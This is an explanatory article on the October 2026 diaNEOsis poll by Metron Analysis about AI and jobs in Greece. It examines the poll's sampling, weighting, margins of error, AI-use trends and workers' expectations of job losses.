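# The October 2026 diaNEOsis poll on artificial intelligence and jobs in Greece

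## What is the diaNEOsis poll on AI and work, and what did it find?

In October 2026 the polling company Metron Analysis asked 1,101 people in Greece about artificial intelligence (AI) and work. The Greek think tank diaNEOsis commissioned the poll, its third on AI that year. Three in four respondents expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Greek news sites were reporting the results by 28 November.

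The poll also found that nearly nine in ten workers had tried AI applications, and that fewer than one in four felt very or extremely ready for changes in their work, according to *Καθημερινά χρησιμοποιούν οι Έλληνες την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on the Cretan news site Cretalive. Among workers who know AI, 59% expected it to take over some or all of their duties. Fewer, 29%, feared that their job would disappear within five years. Both figures come from *Τρεις στους τέσσερις Έλληνες φοβούνται απώλειες θέσεων εργασίας από την AI* (2026), published by the financial news site Euro2day on 3 December.

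### The think tank and the pollster

diaNEOsis is a non-profit company that commissions studies and opinion polls about Greece and publishes them. The businessman Dimitris Daskalopoulos founded it, and its director general is Dionysis Nikolaou. For its AI polls it hires Metron Analysis to do the interviewing, then brings out the results in several forms. The January poll, for instance, led to a full results report, diaNEOsis's *Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) ("What Greeks believe about artificial intelligence"). A short brochure gave the highlights. Yannis Balampanidis, Stratos Fanaras and Penny Apostolopoulou (2026) wrote the pollster's own account under the same title as the results report.

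diaNEOsis also publishes essays by academics. Iraklis Vogiatzis (2026), in *Οι Έλληνες για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, discussed the January results as a mixture of hope and worry about an uncertain future; Vogiatzis is a postdoctoral researcher at the Hellenic Open University. In June came an essay on the ethics of AI in Greece, Charalampos Tsekeris's *Ηθικοί προβληματισμοί για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στην Ελλάδα* (2026). Tsekeris, who chairs the country's national commission on bioethics and the ethics of technology, treats AI as a major social and political phenomenon and no longer a merely technical matter. Essays of this kind carry their authors' views, and a reader who meets a strong statement "from diaNEOsis" about AI should check whether it is a poll result or an essayist's opinion.

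Metron Analysis is a commercial pollster whose president and chief executive, Fanaras, co-wrote the January account with two others. Its other clients include some with a clear stake in questions about work. In September 2025 the research institute of Greece's main trade union confederation presented a Metron Analysis survey in which nine in ten people favoured a shorter working week, as Protothema's *Metron Analysis survey* (2025) reported. The confederation was then preparing strikes against a government labour bill. It helps to know who commissioned a poll, because the client picks the subject and usually has a say in the questions.

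### Three polls in one year

The January poll covered general attitudes to AI. Metron Analysis interviewed 1,111 people aged 17 and over between 8 and 13 January, partly by telephone and partly online, and diaNEOsis published the results in March. diaNEOsis (2026) reported in its brochure that 65% had used AI. One in two agreed that AI "has access to reliable sources" and makes no mistakes, yet only 14% would trust it to choose a partner for them. diaNEOsis singled out two feelings about AI, interest and wariness. Metron Analysis commented that AI had entered people's lives so recently and quickly that their feelings about it had not yet gained any depth.

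The May poll was about ethics. It surveyed 1,103 people, again aged 17 and over, from 4 to 9 May. The results came out as Part B of the diaNEOsis series (2026), under the same main title as in March. In the poll's brochure, diaNEOsis (2026) reported that 55% thought AI would make up for the energy it consumes by solving major world problems, while 37% thought it would add to the burden on the environment. The think tank presented the poll at a public event at the Athens Conservatoire on 27 May. According to the programme, *ΑΙ & Ανθρώπινες Αξίες* (2026), the main speaker was Christos Papadimitriou, a theoretical computer scientist at Columbia University.

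The October poll was about work. Its sample was almost the same size as before, but the three polls can be compared only where Metron Analysis repeated a question. It repeated the question of whether people have used AI, for which the May figure was 69%. The polls otherwise asked about different topics, so a May result on ethics has no counterpart in October.

### The net job effect

The main October result is about a difference between two numbers. The net job effect of a technology is the number of jobs it creates minus the number it eliminates:

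net job effect = jobs created − jobs eliminated

Suppose an imaginary country has 1,000,000 jobs. Over ten years, AI eliminates 120,000 of them, mostly in call centres, translation and routine office work, and creates 150,000 others. Some of the new jobs involve building and supervising AI systems. Many more arise because AI makes certain services cheaper, so customers buy more of them and firms hire staff for the parts that people still do. The net job effect is plus 30,000, even though almost one in eight of the original jobs has disappeared.

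In a second hypothetical country of the same size, AI eliminates 50,000 jobs and creates 20,000, a net loss of 30,000. People who expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates would be right there but wrong in the first country. Yet more than twice as many people lost their jobs in the first country. The 150,000 new jobs may not help them, since those jobs may be in another city or require skills that a dismissed translator doesn't have.

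So the finding is narrower than Euro2day's headline, which reads in English "Three in four Greeks fear job losses from AI". Someone who fears and expects many job losses, but believes AI will create even more jobs than it destroys, fits the headline but isn't among the three in four. Conversely, someone may expect a small net loss without fearing it, perhaps because they are about to retire.

The three in four agree that AI will cost Greece jobs on balance, but the figure doesn't show how many jobs they expect it to lose. A respondent who expects a net loss of 2,000 jobs and one who expects a net loss of a million are both in the group. The net effect of AI on jobs also differs from the change in employment. Suppose AI costs a country 20,000 jobs on balance while hotels and building sites add 60,000 for unrelated reasons. Employment rises by 40,000, but the pessimists about AI are still right,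 because it would have risen by 60,000 without AI. Employment statistics alone therefore cannot show whether the three in four are correct. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without AI, which is much harder to get than a count of jobs.

### What a percentage is a percentage of

The percentages in the October results are shares of different groups. "Three in four" refers to Greeks in general, "nearly nine in ten" to workers, and 59% to workers who know AI.

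In May, 69% of the population had used AI, and in November the press reported that nearly nine in ten workers had tried it. These figures cover different groups, so the gap of about twenty percentage points does not by itself show that AI use rose over those six months. Suppose that 500 people in a population of 1,000 have a job and 500 do not (pensioners, students, the unemployed, people who look after a household). If 450 of the workers (90%) and 240 of the others (48%) have used AI, the total is 690 people, or 69% of the population. Both figures can therefore be true on the same day, without any change in use.

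The 59% also covers only workers who know AI. If 480 of the 500 imaginary workers know AI, 59% of them is about 283 people, a little over a quarter of the whole population. It would therefore be wrong to write that most Greeks expect AI to take over their duties, and pensioners, for example, have no job duties to take over. Euro2day's summary gives no base for the 29% who fear for their own job, which could be a share of all workers or only of those who know AI. The difference is small. If nearly nine in ten workers have tried AI, at least that many know it. So even if the 29% covers only workers who know AI, and none of the others are afraid, the figure for all workers would still be about 26%.

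The choice of base usually depends on the question. A question about the respondent's own job can only go to people who have one, but anyone can be asked about jobs in the country as a whole. The main October result therefore includes the views of many people without jobs, who may forecast as well as workers do but are forecasting what will happen to other people's jobs.

### Tasks, one's own job and the total

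The October poll gives a figure for each of three possible meanings of "AI will take our jobs": that AI will take over tasks, eliminate the speaker's own job, or reduce the total number of jobs.

| Claim | October result | Base |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take over tasks | 59% expect it to take over some or all of their duties | Workers who know AI |
| AI will eliminate my job | 29% fear this within five years | Workers, possibly only those who know AI |
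| AI will reduce the total number of jobs | Three in four expect it to eliminate more than it creates | Greeks in general |

Suppose an accountant's office has ten bookkeepers who spend half their day typing in invoices, and it buys an AI system that reads the invoices. All ten lose a large task, but whether they lose their jobs depends on the owner and the customers. If there is enough other work, such as advising clients or chasing unpaid bills, all ten may stay. If there isn't, the owner may cut four jobs. Even then, total employment may not fall, because the office now charges less and its clients, mostly small shops, may spend the savings on an extra shop assistant.

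A job can also disappear without AI taking over any of its tasks. For example, a language school's receptionist may lose their job because pupils have started practising with a chatbot at home. A worker in that position could reasonably deny that AI will take over their duties and still fear for their job.

Researchers make similar distinctions. The European Training Foundation (2026), an agency of the European Union, reviewed the literature on AI and labour markets and found that studies tend to present their results around three scenarios, in which AI displaces jobs by automating them fully, creates jobs, or transforms them by changing the tasks they contain. Early studies concentrated on displacement and were pessimistic. According to the review, later and more refined studies recognise transformation as the most common effect, meaning that the occupation survives but some of its tasks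 become more important and others less so. On that reading, the 59% expect the most common of the three outcomes. Their answer is also broad, covering both a worker who will hand over a single task and one who will hand over everything.

Three in four Greeks expect a net loss of jobs, while only 29% of workers fear for their own, and these findings are compatible. In the second imaginary country above, AI eliminates more jobs than it creates, but 95% of existing jobs survive. People there who expect a net loss are right, and so are nearly all the workers who feel safe. The time frames may also differ. The question about workers' own jobs covered the next five years, so the 29% doesn't include workers who expect to be replaced in ten.

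The total also can't be calculated from the 29%. Even if every worker in Greece could foresee perfectly whether their own job would survive, adding up their answers would give only the number of existing jobs that will disappear. It would leave out the jobs that AI will create, because nobody holds those yet.

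## How was the poll carried out, and how exact are its figures?

For the January and May polls, according to diaNEOsis's results reports, Metron Analysis telephoned some respondents at randomly generated numbers and sent a web questionnaire to others who had signed up to answer surveys. The October poll's method, exact interview dates, question wording and split between telephone and web do not seem to be public as of early December 2026. The newspaper Efsyn (2026) reported many October results in *Πόσο έχει διεισδύσει η ΑΙ στην εργασία* ("How far AI has penetrated work") without any of these details. It did call the poll the third part of the series, and the sample was about as large as before, so Metron Analysis very probably used the same method again.

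### From random numbers to 1,101 people

In random digit dialling, a computer takes the number ranges that telephone companies use and fills in the remaining digits at random. Interviewers call the resulting numbers, many of which turn out to be dead or to belong to a business. This method reaches people with unlisted numbers as easily as anyone else. diaNEOsis reported that the telephone sample was half landlines and half mobiles in January, and 52% landlines and 48% mobiles in May. Landlines alone would miss many younger people. About thirty interviewers made the calls each time, and supervisors listened in on 24% of the telephone interviews in January and 18% in May.

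The web respondents come from an online panel. Metron Analysis picks panel members at random within quotas, which are target numbers for particular groups. For example, if the target is 60 women aged 25 to 39, the company invites women of that age until 60 have answered. The respondents then resemble the population on every characteristic that has a quota, but may differ from it on others. diaNEOsis doesn't list the quotas.

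The lower age limit of 17 is the voting age in Greece and is common in Greek polls. The poll has no upper limit, so a large part of the sample is past working age (28% were 65 or older in May).

In January, 555 people answered by telephone and 556 online, and Metron Analysis combined them into one sample. Each group therefore accounts for about half of every overall percentage. For example, if 78% of telephone respondents and 72% of online respondents expected a net loss of jobs, the published figure would be 75%. diaNEOsis's tables break down the answers by sex, age, education, income and several other characteristics, but not by whether people answered by telephone or online, so readers can't see how much the two groups' answers differed.

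A much smaller share of interviews used to be done online. Balampanidis, Apostolopoulou and Fanaras (2024) wrote in *Τι πιστεύουν οι Έλληνες* ("What Greeks believe") that Metron Analysis interviewed 902 people by telephone and only 201 online for a general survey in early 2024. Greek pollsters often combine the two methods. For a survey on trust in the state commissioned by the Heinrich Böll Foundation (2025), Kapa Research surveyed 714 people by telephone and 581 through its web panel. The research institute Eteron (2024) had an AI poll done entirely with an online panel.

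### Weighting

Some groups are more likely to answer a poll than others, and pollsters correct for this afterwards by weighting the answers. Suppose women are 52% of the population but only 48% of the people who answered. Each woman's answer is then multiplied by 52/48, or about 1.08, and each man's by 48/52, or about 0.92.

Metron Analysis weighted the January sample by sex and age only. In May it also weighted by region and by whether people live in a town or in the country, and the share of rural residents rose from 10.9% to 18.2%. The January sample had evidently included too few of them. Some of the difference between the January and May figures may therefore come from the change in weighting, which makes it harder to measure the growth of AI use.

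Neither list of weights includes education, which is a more serious gap. diaNEOsis reported that 55% of the May sample had a university-level qualification, but graduates are a minority of Greek adults. In that sample, 82% of graduates had used AI, compared with 54% of everyone else. If we assume for illustration that graduates are 35% of adults, the share of Greeks who had used AI in May would be about 64%, not the 69% that diaNEOsis published. The October figures for AI use are probably too high for the same reason. The expectation of job losses may depend less on education, since Efsyn reported that respondents at every level of education were concerned about what AI will do to their work.

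### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample differs a little from the population by chance. The usual formula for the margin of error at 95% confidence is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of people asked. For the main October result, p is 0.75 and n is 1,101. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.25 gives 0.1875, and dividing by 1,101 gives 0.00017. The square root of that is 0.01305, and 1.96 times this is 0.0256, or about 2.6 percentage points. The range runs from 72.4% to 77.6%. If Metron Analysis drew a great many random samples of this size and worked out such a range for each, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true figure.

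The formula gives the largest margin of error when p is 50%. For 1,101 people, that maximum is just under 3 points, which agrees with the ±3% that diaNEOsis stated in January and May. "Three in four" is rounded, so if the exact result was 74% or 76%, the range shifts by a point.

Results for workers are less exact because they come from fewer people. The number of workers in the October sample isn't public, but the earlier polls allow an estimate. Employees, the self-employed, business owners and farmers made up 57% of the sample in January and 58% in May, which would be about 630 people in October. In May, roughly nine in ten of them knew what AI is, which would leave about 570 in October. The 59% who expect AI to take over duties and the 29% who fear for their own job are both shares of this smaller group. Euro2day's summary didn't make clear which group the 29% referred to, but Efsyn attributed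 the figure to workers who know AI.

| October result | People asked | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% expect a net loss of jobs | 1,101 | ±2.6 points |
| 88% of workers use AI | about 630 | ±2.5 points |
| 59% expect AI to take over duties | about 570 | ±4.0 points |
| 29% fear for their job within five years | about 570 | ±3.7 points |

The margin of error for small groups is too wide to be of much use. With 60 respondents and an answer near 50%, it is almost 13 points either way. diaNEOsis puts an asterisk on groups of fewer than 60 and calls their figures indicative. In May it put two asterisks on business owners because there were fewer than 30 of them. A newspaper report on what "Greek entrepreneurs" or "Greek students" think of AI may rely on a few dozen interviews.

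### Why the real uncertainty is larger

The formula holds for a simple random sample in which everyone counts equally. Weighting breaks the second condition. When some people count for more than others, a few individuals have a larger influence on the result, and chance has more room. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective n = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

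If half of 1,101 respondents had a weight of 0.6 and the other half a weight of 1.4, the effective sample would be about 950 people, and the margin for the 75% would grow from 2.6 to 2.8 points. More uneven weights could bring it above 3. diaNEOsis doesn't publish the weights, but the January tables show signs of weighting. Students were 6% of that sample, which would be about 67 people, yet diaNEOsis marked them as a group of fewer than 60. Presumably Metron Analysis reached too few students and the weights made up the difference.

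The panel causes a different problem. To use the margin-of-error formula, pollsters need to know the chance that a given Greek would be selected, and that chance is unknown because panel members volunteered to answer surveys online. Pollsters still use the formula. Eteron's poll, for example, had a stated maximum error of 2.9% although every respondent came from a panel. A stricter reader could apply the formula only to the telephone half of the October poll, about 550 people, which would give a margin of 3.6 points for the 75% figure.

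Surveying more panel members wouldn't reduce any bias in who joins the panel. If the web respondents differ from the population by 6 points on some question and the telephone respondents match it exactly, the combined result is 3 points off. The calculated margin of error is smaller than that and doesn't include this bias.

The poll probably overstates AI use and understates pessimism about AI, though by how much is harder to guess. In January 4.5% of respondents, and 15.5% of those aged 65 and over, never went online for news or entertainment. Such people are unlikely to join a web panel, and people who do join probably use AI more than others their age. People who don't use AI are also more pessimistic about it. In May 41% of them thought its effects on people's lives were rather negative, compared with 12% of users.

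This has little effect on the main result. Suppose that AI users make up 69% of the sample but 64% of the population, and that the share expecting a net loss of jobs is 20 points higher among non-users than among users. Correcting the mix would move 5% of the sample from one group to the other and raise the 75% figure by one point. The correction would be larger if panel members also differ from other people in ways unrelated to AI use, but this can't be checked from the published tables.

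The telephone half also has weaknesses. Many people don't answer unknown numbers, and many who do answer refuse to take part. diaNEOsis gives no response rate for January or May. Someone with a landline and two mobiles has three chances of receiving a call. People may also answer an interviewer differently than they would answer questions on a screen, for example by claiming to know more about AI than they do.

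### The missing question wording

A poll's questions can skew its results by more than a few points, and the lack of an October report matters most here because without one we don't know the exact question. Respondents could have been given only two options, "AI will eliminate more jobs than it creates" and "AI will create more jobs than it eliminates." Those who expect little change would then have had to pick a side or refuse to answer.

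The May poll suggests how many people that could affect. When it asked whether AI's effects on people's lives are rather positive, neutral or rather negative, 31% chose "neutral". If 30% of Greeks likewise expect AI to make little difference to the number of jobs, and two thirds of them chose "more lost" because the question had only two options, those answers would account for 20 of the 75 points. The other 55 would come from people who really expect a net loss, which is still a majority but a much smaller one.

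Alternatively, Metron Analysis may have read out a series of statements and asked whether people agreed, as it did for part of the January poll. Efsyn's summary gives this some support, because it lists the net job effect alongside other predictions, such as that AI will absorb dull routine work and create new occupations. Some respondents tend to agree with such statements whatever their content. If one in ten did so, 75% agreement overall would correspond to about 72% among the rest. This format would therefore also raise the result, though by less than in the example with two options.

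The "don't know" figures have a similar but smaller problem. In the January and May tables, diaNEOsis marked this answer as spontaneous, meaning that respondents had to volunteer it. Only 0.3% did so on the May question about AI's effects, though very likely more people were unsure.

The wording also determines which respondents a percentage covers. The May question about AI's effects went only to the 95.6% who knew or had heard of AI. Above the detailed table, diaNEOsis mistakenly described this group as AI users, although the table has a column for non-users. If Metron Analysis limited the October question on jobs in the same way, the 75% is a share of about 1,050 people and equals 72% of the whole sample.

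The figure for workers' own use of AI is uncertain for a similar reason. Cretalive wrote that nearly nine in ten workers had tried AI applications, while Efsyn wrote that 88% use AI. Some people who have tried AI may not use it now. In January and May the question was whether people had ever used AI, so Cretalive's version is probably closer to what Metron Analysis asked.

### How far to trust the figures

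About half of the respondents probably came from random telephone numbers, so the results don't depend on internet volunteers alone, as Eteron's did. The same company ran all three polls within a year, by much the same method. Any bias in the panel was probably similar each time, so it largely cancels out when the polls are compared, provided that the questions and weights are the same.

Metron Analysis asked people in both January and May whether they knew what AI was, which gives a direct check on how steady the method is. In January 80.1% knew, 14.9% had heard something and 5% didn't know. In May, with different weights, the figures were 80.8%, 14.8% and 4.4%. The close match suggests that chance and the change of weights had little effect on that question, though both polls could share a bias.

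These sources of error matter more for some findings than for others. The share who expect AI to take over duties, 59%, is 9 points above half, and a bias of a few points combined with an awkwardly worded question could account for most of that margin. The main result is 25 points above half. Sampling error and the panel together are very unlikely to explain a margin that large, so the question's wording is the only plausible reason the true majority could be far smaller than three in four.

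## How fast is the use of AI growing in Greece?

The share of people in Greece who have used AI rose by about one percentage point a month between January and May 2026, from 65% to 69% of respondents in Metron Analysis surveys. A Metron Analysis survey from October 2025 found only 47%, but that figure probably isn't comparable with the later two.

As of early December, no October 2026 figure for the whole population seems to be public, but there is one for workers. It can be compared with the January and May polls, because diaNEOsis broke down the answers to both by type of employment. The worker figures for those two months are averages of the figures for employees, the self-employed and business owners, weighted by the size of each group.

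| Interviews | Everyone | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 47% | no figure |
| January 2026 | 65% | about 78% |
| May 2026 | 69% | about 82% |
| October 2026 | no figure | 88% |

### The jump from 47% to 65%

If the first two figures in the table are comparable, AI use grew by 18 points in three months and then by 4 points in the next four months. A jump of 18 points is too large to be chance, so either Greeks took up AI about six times as fast at the end of 2025 as they did afterwards, or the two surveys measured different things.

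diaNEOsis doesn't treat the 47% as part of its series. The May report has a chart of changes since previous polls, and the only earlier figure for AI use in it is the 65%. (The chart labels that poll "March", when diaNEOsis published it, so a reader could easily think that the 4 points came in two months.)

A different mix of telephone and web interviews could account for much of the jump. Half of the January respondents came from an online panel, compared with fewer than one in five in Metron Analysis's general survey of early 2024. If, for example, 50% of people reached by telephone and 80% of panel members had used AI, a poll with 18% of its interviews online would show that 55% of Greeks had used it, and one with half online would show 65%, even if use had not grown between the two polls.

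The wording of the question also affects the figures. In January and May, Metron Analysis asked whether people had *ever* used AI, which includes anyone who tried a chatbot once. In May, 12% of users said they used AI less often than a few times a week. If all of them had answered no to "Do you use AI?", the May figure would have been 61%. Unless the October 2025 survey turns out to have used the same question and a similar mix of interviews, it is safer to start the series in January.

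### From January to May

These two polls asked the same question, so the main doubt is whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. Both polls have a sampling error, and the standard error of the difference combines them:

standard error = √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the two sample sizes. With 65% of 1,111 people and 69.2% of 1,103, this is

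√(0.65 × 0.35/1,111 + 0.692 × 0.308/1,103) = √(0.000205 + 0.000193) ≈ 0.020

or 2.0 percentage points. The rise was 4.2 points, which is 2.1 standard errors. Statisticians usually require at least 1.96 before they call a difference significant, so this one only just qualifies. If AI use hadn't changed at all, about one pair of polls in 28 would still show a gap this wide in one direction or the other. The 95% range for the true rise runs from 0.3 to 8.1 points, so use may have hardly moved or may have grown by two points a month.

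Even that slightly overstates the evidence for a rise, because the calculation ignores the weighting. If weighting makes each sample only as informative as 950 interviews, the standard error grows to 2.15 points and the rise is 1.95 standard errors, just below the threshold. The poll can't support the claim that AI use "continues to grow rapidly", which the news site To Manifesto made in its report on the May poll.

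In Attica, the region around Athens, the share who had used AI rose from 70% in January to 81% in May. In the rest of the country it rose only from 62% to 63%, so practically the whole national increase came from Attica. This may be partly because Metron Analysis gave rural residents more weight in May, which would hold down the figures outside the capital if rural people use AI less. In that case the true national rise was a little larger than 4 points. But when many subgroups are compared, one is likely to show a large change by chance, and I wouldn't conclude from two polls that AI use stood still outside Athens.

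### From May to October

The same test gives a clearer result for workers, whose share rose from about 82% to 88%. With some 630 workers in each poll, the standard error of the difference is 2.0 points, so the rise of almost 6 points is 2.8 standard errors. The rise since January is 10 points, or nearly five standard errors, which is far more than chance would produce.

This assumes that the 88% comes from the same question and base as the earlier figures. If it includes only current users, as Efsyn's wording suggests, use has grown faster since May than the table shows, because the May figure includes people who tried AI and stopped using it.

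An error about the base would work the other way. Efsyn and Cretalive referred simply to workers, but Euro2day specified "workers who know AI" for another October result. In May about 90% of workers said they knew what AI was, and practically all users were among them, so about 91% of the workers who knew AI had used it. If the 88% is a share of that narrower group, use among workers hasn't grown since May at all. (It would make little difference if the group also included people who had merely heard of AI, since that covered more than 99% of workers in May.)

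If the share of people without a job who had used AI stayed at May's level of about 51% while the share among workers reached 88%, the national figure in October would be between 72% and 73%. With samples of this size, it would have to reach about 73% to differ significantly from May's 69%. So even if diaNEOsis publishes a higher national figure for October, the increase since May may again be too small to distinguish from chance.

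### Daily use and other meanings of "use"

In the May poll, 37.3% of AI users, or about 26% of everyone polled, used AI every day. To Manifesto reported the first figure and made clear that it was a share of users. The second follows because users were 69.2% of the sample (0.692 × 0.373 = 0.258).

| How often, May 2026 | Share of users | Share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 37% | 26% |
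| A few times a week | 51% | 35% |
| More rarely | 12% | 8% |
| Never used AI | – | 31% |

The statement that nine in ten users turn to AI every week comes from the first two rows, which add up to 88% of users. The October figure for workers is also 88%, but this is a coincidence. Cretalive adds to the confusion by running the October poll under a headline that Greeks use AI daily, while the summary below it is about workers who have tried it.

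The frequency question offered only three answers. Someone who uses a chatbot three times a month had to choose between "a few times a week" and "more rarely", and some may have chosen the first. Most users do not pay for AI. diaNEOsis's brochure on the May poll reports that one in four users had a subscription to at least one AI application, which is about 18% of the population.

The polls count as users only people who realise they have used AI. In January, 71% of those who said they had never used it went online every day for news or entertainment. Many of them have probably read an AI-written summary at the top of a page of search results. Google's AI Overview produces such summaries automatically, yet about 40% of self-described AI users said they never used it, compared with only 5% who said they never used ChatGPT. For many Greeks, using AI seems to mean opening a chatbot and typing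 a question. The figures may therefore rise partly because people come to recognise AI in services they already use.

### Use at work

An estimated 82% of workers in Greece had tried AI, based on the May tables, while about 73% used it at least a few times a week and 33% used it daily. Across the euro area, 44% of workers use AI at least weekly, according to a European Central Bank survey reported by Newpost (2026). The May tables don't show how much of the use in Greece was for work rather than personal tasks.

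A survey by the Greek polling company MARC found that 82% use AI at work and one in three worry about losing their job, according to The Paper's *Έρευνα MARC* (2026). MARC concluded that skills and organised training weren't keeping pace with the spread of AI. It presented the survey at the annual conference of ELSEKEK, an association of companies that run vocational training centres. Those companies would benefit if employers and the state spent more on training, which is a reason to look closely at how MARC asked about training, but not to dismiss the result.

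The 82% figure for workers who use AI in their job looks too high. If 88% of workers have tried AI, then 93% of those who have tried it use it for work, which is hard to believe in a country with so many waiters, drivers and builders. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this, since even a survey of 500 workers would have a margin of only about 3 points. MARC may have reached too many office workers, or respondents may have counted anything they did with AI during working hours.

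In 2025 the research company Focus Bari found that 68% had never used AI at work, so 32% had. That figure is too old to describe Greek workplaces at the end of 2026. The 50-point gap between 32% and 82% does not measure growth either. By comparison, the share of workers who have tried AI for any purpose rose by 10 points between January and October.

Part of the gap may arise because one percentage covers all adults and the other only workers. If Focus Bari put its question to all adults, 57% of whom had a job, and everyone without a job answered "never", the 32% would be 56% of workers. The gap would then shrink by almost half, from 50 points to 26. A stricter idea of what counts as use at work, real growth and differences between the samples could explain some of the rest.

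### Who uses AI

Age makes the largest difference. The table shows, for each poll, the share of each group who had ever used AI. It also shows the share of each group, including non-users, who used it daily in May.

| Group | Ever used, January | Ever used, May | Daily, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 17–24 | 87% | 93% | 50% |
| Aged 25–39 | 87% | 91% | 38% |
| Aged 40–54 | 74% | 80% | 32% |
| Aged 55–64 | 63% | 68% | 20% |
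| Aged 65 and over | 34% | 37% | 6% |
| Secondary education or less | 50% | 54% | 18% |
| University degree | 71% | 78% | 30% |
| Postgraduate degree | 89% | 90% | 37% |
| Household income under €1,000 a month | 55% | 52% | 23% |
| Household income over €3,000 a month | 85% | 90% | 37% |

The youngest group was two and a half times as likely as the oldest to have tried AI, but about eight times as likely to use it every day. The daily use figure for people aged 65 and over is rough, because it comes from fewer than 60 users.

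People in the poorest households were much less likely to have tried AI, but those who had tried it used it about as often as rich users did, or slightly more (44% daily, against 41%). The obstacle for poorer people therefore seems to be starting to use AI. Some of the difference in who has tried it must also be due to age and education, since many pensioners have low incomes and left school early. The published tables don't separate the effects of income, age and education.

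The share who had used AI fell from 55% to 52% in the poorest households, which is well within the margin of error, but rose from 62% to 77% in households with €1,501 to €2,000 a month. The income groups may not contain the same kinds of people in both polls, because the share who declined to state their income or didn't know it rose from 8% to 16%.

*Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη και Ανισότητες στην Ελλάδα* (2026) ("Artificial intelligence and inequalities in Greece"), which Eteron published in November, also examines inequality, comparing 2024 with 2026. Eteron conducted its 2024 poll entirely online, so the poll will tend to understate the gap between young and old.

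More than nine in ten people under 40 have already used AI, so growth in the national figure now depends mostly on older people. If everyone under 65 had used AI and the share among those aged 65 and over stayed at its May level, the national figure would be 82%.

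## What do Greeks expect AI to do to jobs in general and to their own?

Three in four respondents in October expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. The remaining quarter includes people who expect a net gain, people who expect no difference and people who gave no answer, so the share of Greeks who expect a net gain is at most about one in four and probably lower. Respondents also predicted new occupations, which is consistent with a net loss because a new occupation may employ far fewer people than the old one did.

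### A similar question in January

Metron Analysis had already asked about jobs in January, in different words. Interviewers named fourteen areas of life, from science to finding a partner, and asked how AI would affect each one. diaNEOsis reported these answers for jobs:

| Expected effect of AI on jobs, January 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11.1% |
| Rather positive | 17.2% |
| Rather negative | 36.0% |
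| Negative | 34.3% |
| No answer | 1.4% |

The percentages are based on the 95% of the sample who knew or had heard of AI, about 1,055 people. Of these, 70.3% expected a negative effect, but half of them chose the milder answer. No similar breakdown is known for the three in four in October, who may also include many people who lean only slightly that way.

The January respondents were much more hopeful about business than about jobs. 80.8% expected AI to have a good effect on how companies run, and 66.9% expected the same for labour productivity. So at least 37% expected AI to be good for productivity and bad for jobs (66.9 + 70.3 − 100 = 37.2), and much of the pessimism about jobs seems to come from people who expect AI to improve productivity. These views are compatible. If an insurance office can handle the same number of claims with eight clerks instead of ten, it has become more productive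 and two clerks are out of work.

The two polls show that a large majority was already pessimistic in January, but not that opinion has moved since. The pessimistic share was 70% in January and 75% in October. If the two questions had been identical, the standard error of the difference would be 1.9 points and the rise of 4.7 points would be statistically significant. But if the exact figure behind October's "three in four" was 73%, the rise is only 2.7 points, which could easily be chance. The wording also differs. Someone who thinks AI will make jobs duller or more closely supervised, without reducing their number, could answer "negative" in January and still not expect a net loss of jobs in October.

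### Duties, jobs and readiness

Euro2day reported that among workers who know AI, 59% expect it to take over some or all of their duties and 29% fear their job will disappear within five years. The 29% is close to the one in three found in the MARC survey.

At least half of the workers who expect AI to take over duties don't fear losing their job within five years. They presumably expect to hand over some tasks and keep doing the others. The proportion who do fear losing their job is 29 in 59 if everyone with that fear also expects AI to take over duties, and lower if some workers fear for their job for another reason.

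Fewer than one in four workers feel very or extremely ready for the changes in their work, according to Cretalive. Since 88% of workers have tried AI, at least 63% have tried it without feeling very ready. This isn't surprising, because using a chatbot to find a recipe or translate an email does little to prepare a payroll clerk for software that automates payroll.

The more than 75% of workers who don't feel very or extremely ready for the changes are not all unprepared. Some feel moderately ready, and others, such as a plasterer who expects no changes, may see nothing to get ready for. No more than 29% of workers fear losing their job to these changes in the next five years, so at least 46% neither feel very ready nor expect to lose their job.

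### What the 29% would mean in jobs

About 4.3 million people in Greece have a job, and 29% of that is 1.25 million. This is slightly too high, because the 29% covers only workers who know AI, roughly nine in ten of the total. If none of the others lost their job, the calculation would be

0.29 × 0.90 × 4.3 million ≈ 1.12 million

Given the margin of error alone, the figure could be anywhere from about 1.0 to 1.3 million. Greece lost roughly 1.1 million jobs between 2008 and 2013, the worst years of its debt crisis, and unemployment rose above 27%. If every worker who is afraid were right, AI would eliminate about as many jobs in five years as the crisis did. However, the crisis figure is a net loss, while the 1.12 million doesn't account for any jobs that AI creates.

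Workers may also fear losing their job to AI while considering it unlikely, so the share who are afraid is not a forecast of the share of jobs that will be lost. Suppose that the workers who are afraid put the chance of losing their job to AI at 40% on average, and that the rest put it at 5%. About 26% of workers are afraid, so the expected loss is 0.26 × 40% + 0.74 × 5%, or about 14% of jobs. That would be some 600,000 jobs, just over half the number that the simple multiplication gives.

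### Wages and differences between groups

Athens Voice's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε στο γραφείο* (2026) ("AI has entered the office") covers the October poll's results on wages and on differences by income, among other subjects. Wages need a separate question because a worker can keep a job and still earn less. For example, a translation agency might stop paying a translator for translations and pay half as much for correcting a machine's draft. A translator who foresaw this could truthfully say that they didn't fear for their job. The 29% is therefore not the share of workers who expect AI to harm them.

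The January report has more detail on who is pessimistic. diaNEOsis found that women, people aged 40 to 64, the unemployed and people of lower social class were more likely than others to expect a negative effect on jobs. The answers about productivity are close to a mirror image:

| Group, January 2026 | Expect a positive effect on productivity |
|---|---|
| Men | 75.5% |
| Women | 58.9% |
| Postgraduate degree | 79.8% |
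| Secondary education | 56.4% |
| Upper and upper-middle class | 76.3% |
| Lower-middle class | 55.4% |

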